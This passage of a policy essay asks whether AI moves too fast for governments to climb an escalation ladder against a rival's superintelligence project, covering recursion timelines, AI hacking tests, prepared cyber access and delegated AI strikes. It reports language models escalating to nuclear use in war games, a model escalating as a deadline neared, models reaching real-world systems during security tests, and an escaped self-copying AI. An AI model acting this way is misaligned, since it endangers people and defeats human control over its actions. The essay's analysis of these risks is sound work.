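Some precautions would suit either strategy. Mueller thinks getting better at tracing cyberattacks is plainly worthwhile, and many kinds of backup do little to threaten a rival. But private companies would have to install most of these protections, and he expects them to resist the loss of efficiency unless someone convinces them the danger is real.

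## Whether AI moves too fast for a ladder

An escalation ladder is useful only if a government has time to take one step, see how its rival responds and decide whether to take another. Many people doubt that AI will allow this, for three reasons that could each be true without the others. Some fear that a project could reach superintelligence before its rivals finish responding. Others fear that AI-run cyberattacks will leave victims no time to react, or that governments will hand decisions to machines and lose the chance to pause.

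### How long five rungs take

On each rung, a government has to find out what its rival is doing, choose a measure, carry it out and wait for the rival to respond. Suppose each rung takes seven weeks.

| Step | Weeks |
|---|---|
| Detect the activity, or check whether the last measure worked | 3 |
| Decide what to do | 1 |
| Carry out the measure | 1 |
| Wait for a reply | 2 |

The figures are invented, but the Cuban missile crisis took about as long. The first Soviet missiles reached Cuba in September 1962, and an American spy plane photographed them on 14 October. The crisis ended two weeks later, so finding the missiles took longer than resolving the crisis.

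Five rungs of seven weeks each take 35 weeks. They fit only if the intervention window, the time between the rival crossing a red line and the point when stopping its project no longer helps, is at least that long. A government could save time by using each two-week wait to choose and prepare its next measure. Every rung after the first would then take five weeks, and all five would take 27 weeks.

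| Intervention window | Rungs that fit, one after another | Rungs that fit, preparing the next while waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 | 5 |
| 13 weeks | 1 | 2 |
| 2 weeks | 0 | 0 |

Preparing the next attack early has a drawback. A rival that sees it coming while still considering the last one may doubt that giving way would stop it.

A government with a 13-week window gets only one or two attempts, so it has good reason to skip the mild measures at the bottom of the ladder and start with one that does lasting damage. With a two-week window, even that would come too late, because detection alone takes three weeks. The government would have to act before the project crossed the red line, on weaker evidence and with a greater risk of attacking a harmless project. No government would know in advance how long its window was.

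### Days, months or years

Abecassis warned in an essay for MIRI that a recursion might outrun any response. He gave no figure, but Hendrycks and Khoja take him to mean days or weeks. They reply that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which they think gives rivals "plenty of time". That seems right if it takes years, but if each rung takes seven weeks, three months is enough for only one attempt.

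Published projections vary a lot. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by a group of forecasters in April 2025, has AI overtaking the best human AI researchers in August 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. That would leave about four months, enough time for two rungs. Forethought, a research group in Oxford, estimated in 2025 that once AI had automated AI research, there was about a 60% chance of more than three years' progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten.

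Much of the disagreement is about computing power. AIs doing research might think a thousand times faster than people, but they would still have to wait for experiments to run on chips. If a fifth of research time is spent on waiting that AI cannot shorten, even infinitely fast researchers could speed up progress only fivefold. The table is for a scenario in which AIs take over research when superintelligence is still five years away at the pace of human researchers.

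| Share of research time that AI cannot shorten | Greatest possible speed-up | Shortest time for five years' progress |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 times | 1 year |
| 5% | 20 times | 13 weeks |
| 0.8% | 125 times | 2 weeks |

A recursion could therefore last only days or weeks if experiments hardly matter or if superintelligence is already close when AIs take over the research. Either is possible. For example, AIs might choose their experiments so well that they need far fewer.

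### Signs of acceleration in late 2026

The leading companies have given mixed accounts of how much AI is speeding up their research. According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of AI capability had risen steadily, and humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* adds that AI agents now control part of the computing power used to develop the next models.

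Both statements may be true, since a lot can change in a few weeks and an interview is less precise than a measurement. Neither describes recursion in the strict sense, because people are still involved.

OpenAI's data look more dramatic. In November it published the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, and the loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, it falls as much in nine months as it previously did in five years.

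In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a pseudonymous critic on the forum LessWrong, gives a more mundane explanation but doesn't claim to be certain of it. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and benefited all at once from two years of ordinary human research and a stock of unused computing power. If it is right, the recent drop is mostly catching up, and progress should slow again.

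Other measures also give some reason for doubt. Two broad indexes of what AI models can do show no such break in their trends, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's possible explanation for the mismatch, which it calls a hypothesis, is that models differ in how well they use extra output. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) tested whether AI agents could invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently found. The agents spent thousands of dollars on computing time, and their best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain.

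In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought separates evidence that AI will soon automate AI research from evidence that progress will then accelerate. The distinction matters for the ladder because earlier automation brings the start of the window closer, while acceleration makes the window shorter. Davidson sees strong new evidence that automation is coming sooner and moderate evidence that acceleration would follow. Acceleration is harder to test now because nobody has yet run a laboratory without human researchers.

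Davidson was responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave outside evaluators unusual access. Even with that access, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A foreign government relying on satellites and stolen messages would know much less, so three weeks for detection may be optimistic.

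### Attacks that take hours

AI has become much faster at breaking into computer networks. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with good defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into it without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs.

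| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute had spent five months building the network and expected it to remain a useful test for much longer.

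The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the models from hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. A secret AI project might have staff monitoring its network day and night, and its most valuable systems might have no connection to the internet.

Even if real attacks became this fast, climbing a ladder would not become much faster. If AI cut the time needed to carry out every measure from a week to a day, five rungs would still take about 31 weeks instead of 35, because detection, decisions and waiting take up most of the time. The saving would be smaller in practice, because AI hacking would not speed up measures such as a trade embargo.

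In September 2026 Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker can let an AI try things and fail, but a defender whose AI mistakenly shuts down a data centre causes the damage the attacker wanted. By November the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks, which were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier attacks but exploited no new kinds of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

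Even if an attack takes only hours, the victim can take longer to respond. A company that loses a training run overnight can spend weeks finding out what happened, and its government can use the new US-China incident channel before deciding what to do. The pressure to reply quickly comes mainly from attacks that threaten the victim's ability to reply at all, such as an attack on nuclear command systems.

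The low cost of AI cyberattacks may be a greater danger to the ladder than their speed. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, attacking a thousand networks like Zero Energy would take about $168,000 of computing. A state that meant to disable one project could afford to attack every building and supplier connected with it, to be sure of success. The victim might see a thousand simultaneous break-ins as the start of a war.

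### Access prepared in advance

A government can save weeks in a crisis by breaking into a rival's systems long beforehand, so that it only has to give an order when the crisis comes. American agencies said the Volt Typhoon hackers had kept their access to some American networks for at least five years. The United States has done much the same. According to a 2016 New York Times report, it prepared a plan called Nitro Zeus to disable Iran's air defences, communications and parts of its power grid if nuclear talks failed and war followed. The talks succeeded, and the United States shelved the plan.

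An attacker can lose prepared access when engineers replace equipment, fix flaws or find the intruder. If the chance of losing it is 10% a month, the chance of keeping it for a year is only 28%. A government that expects an attack will search its networks, so the attacker is most likely to lose access during a crisis, when it is also most likely to want to use it.

This creates pressure to attack before the evidence is good enough. In the earlier example, an alarm about a recursion had about a 30% chance of being right. Suppose that waiting a month would show whether the alarm was right, and that an attack is certain to work as long as the attacker still has access.

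| Chance that the access survives the month | Attack now only if missing a real recursion is worse than attacking a harmless project by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 90% | 24 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 0% | 2.4 |

Given the same evidence about the rival, a fairly cautious leader would wait in the top row and attack in the bottom one. Governments have faced similar pressure from other kinds of preparation. In 1914 Germany's war plan depended on defeating France before Russia could fully mobilise, so its generals saw each day of Russian mobilisation as a loss. On 31 July Germany gave Russia twelve hours to stop mobilising, and it declared war the next day. Historians disagree about how far the military timetables caused the war, but they left little time for diplomacy.

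A state can reduce the pressure by preparing several independent ways in. If each has a 28% chance of lasting the year, there is a 63% chance that at least one of three will survive. AI might also help. If a state could reliably find a new way into a defended network in a day or two, losing an old one would matter less and the state could wait. But AI would also help defenders find intruders, and it is hard to say which effect will be larger.

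### Language models in simulated crises

The remaining worry is that governments will let AI make or shape the decisions themselves. In an early study from 2024, Rivera and colleagues simulated how five language models, all now well out of date, would act as national leaders. In each simulation, one model controlled eight fictional countries for fourteen turns. All five tended to escalate, often by building up arms and sometimes very suddenly, and on rare occasions they used nuclear weapons.

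Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, published a more elaborate set of simulations in 2026. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. They chose actions from a ladder based on Kahn's, which ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model announced an action before choosing what to do, so it could bluff. The simulation sometimes made an action more violent than the one the model had chosen, to imitate accidents.

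At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear war was rare. The ladder had eight options for giving ground, from a small concession to surrender, but no model ever chose one, even when losing badly. The models did sometimes reduce the level of violence.

Payne's most relevant finding is that GPT-5.2 behaved differently when it faced a deadline. It was restrained in games with no fixed end and lost all of them. When it knew that a game would end on a particular turn, it escalated sharply as that turn approached and won three-quarters of the time. Its opponents had come to expect restraint. A short intervention window is also a deadline, so a model that seemed cautious in peacetime tests might give much less cautious advice in the last weeks of a race to superintelligence.

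These games are weak evidence of what would happen in a real crisis. Three models and 21 games are a small sample, newer models may behave differently, and the models had nothing at stake. They may have been imitating the dramatic crises in their training data. A government would also probably use AI to advise its leaders, who could ignore the advice.

Human players have behaved more calmly, at least in games with human leaders on both sides. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two exercises from 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. Some knew how much AI their rival used and others didn't, but this made no significant difference to how they handled the opening crisis. Both groups looked for ways to slow it down, and the players who didn't know sought more diplomatic contact. With so few players, the games could easily have missed a moderate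 effect. People also made every decision, so the games provide little evidence about what happens when a machine makes some of them.

### The Chinese ship

An incident in spring 2026 suggests that AI can escalate a crisis even when it has no authority of its own. During the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to the CNN investigation *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), the military planned to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were preparing to board and planes were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report. An analyst had written it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

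The analyst worked at Special Operations Command Pacific and had asked the chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, since China might have answered a boarding with protests or trade measures. The boarding would still have been an armed operation against a Chinese vessel based on a mistake.

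Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that all of this happened under direct human supervision. An analyst used the chatbot, and commanders acted on the analyst's report. Human supervision did not stop the error from spreading, because the people higher up did not at first know they were relying on a chatbot. Somebody caught the error by checking before the boarding party set off, but a faster operation might have left no time for that check.

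A similar mistake about an AI project would be harder to catch. Sailors who boarded the ship could have looked at the cargo. But if an analyst asked a model whether thousands of intercepted messages showed a recursion, few people could check the answer, and bombing the data centre would destroy much of the evidence.

### Letting an AI strike back

A government that feared it would have very little time to act might go further and let its own AI attack a rival's system without human approval. One advantage is that the AI could respond within minutes at any hour, so a rival could not hope to win by moving before the government's leaders had met. The threat might also be more credible, since no leader could decide at the last moment not to carry it out.

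But removing the human decision saves only one week out of seven. To save most of the rest, the AI would also have to judge whether the rival had crossed a red line, using the same poor evidence that human analysts struggle with. Suppose it reassessed the rival every day, with a 0.5% chance each time of mistaking an innocent project for a recursion. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one unprovoked attack within a year would be 84%.

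The attack might also spread further than anyone intended. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords. An AI ordered to disable one data centre could get into a neighbouring hospital's network in the same way, and its government might find out only when the hospital complained.

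The most serious effect of moving too fast would be to lose the pause between rungs, when the target can give way, explain itself or offer a deal. If two governments both delegated their responses to AI, each system could respond to the other's last move, and the confrontation could be over before either leader woke up. Something similar happened on American stock markets on 6 May 2010, when automated traders reacting to one another helped drive prices down several per cent in minutes. An exchange in Chicago then automatically halted trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. Prices stopped falling and soon recovered most of their losses.

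A five-second pause was enough because the exchange had authority over all the traders. No one has that authority over Washington and Beijing, so each would have to build pauses into its own system and trust that the other had done so. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their agreement did not cover cyberattacks on data centres.

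Delegation looks more reasonable when the AI acts only within its own country's networks. It can cut off an intruder, isolate a damaged machine or save a copy of a model without judging a foreign government's intentions, and people can reverse most of these steps later. The case for letting it act abroad is strongest when the target is an AI that has escaped and is copying itself. There is then no government to bargain with, so losing the pause matters less. But a government that saw a foreign AI attacking machines on its territory might not believe that the escaped AI was the only target.

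### What stays slow

Even if AI software improves quickly, other work, such as making chips, can remain slow. TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started producing large numbers of chips there only in late 2024. Even in a finished factory, an advanced chip takes about three months to make. If a recursion lasted only 13 weeks and designed a much better chip in its first week, it would therefore still have to finish on its old chips.

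Hardware is also slow to replace, which could leave more time to act than the speed of the software suggests. A superintelligence that needs a huge data centre to run would still be vulnerable to attack, and missiles that destroyed the building might set its owner back a year or more. A late strike would still be better than nothing if the owner had not yet used the AI to build weapons or defences. However, the attacker would be bombing a country that might be about to acquire such weapons, and the AI's owner could keep copies of the model. If better algorithms let those copies run on far fewer chips, the advantage of destroying the data centre would disappear.

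The slow pace of building hardware helps less when the chips are already in place. The United States and China both have large data centres in operation, so AI could begin recursively improving itself in one of them without any new construction. The crucial question, which Davidson raises, is whether such AI would keep accelerating on a fixed supply of computing power.

### Choosing a slower trigger

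Governments can also give themselves more time by choosing an earlier red line. Suppose construction of a new data centre starts two years before a recursion there, and a very large training run starts 13 weeks before. The table shows how many of the five rungs would fit in each period.

| Red line | Recursion lasts 2 weeks | Recursion lasts 13 weeks | Recursion lasts 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction begins | 5 | 5 | 5 |
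| Training run begins | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Recursion begins | 0 | 1 | 5 |

If the red line is set at the construction of data centres, it hardly matters who is right about the speed of a recursion. This makes Abecassis's preference for early triggers more sensible, and Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections could support earlier red lines with wider safety margins. But early lines also catch many harmless projects, and they do little about data centres that are already open.

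OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits that would also apply to existing data centres. Each company would promise not to push its models past certain levels of pretraining loss, among other measures, until it could understand and monitor their behaviour well enough. Anthropic's chief scientist responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) by publishing his company's figures. He supports shared measures but points out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in their ability to do AI research.

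Loss would also be an awkward red line between governments because satellites cannot detect it and companies' figures might not be comparable. OpenAI, for example, measured its loss on text taken from its own code. But a voluntary limit on loss has an advantage over every rung of the ladder, because it gains time by slowing a project without anyone attacking it. To keep to the limit, a company would have to believe that its competitors were doing the same, including those in China, which Pachocki's proposal does not bind.
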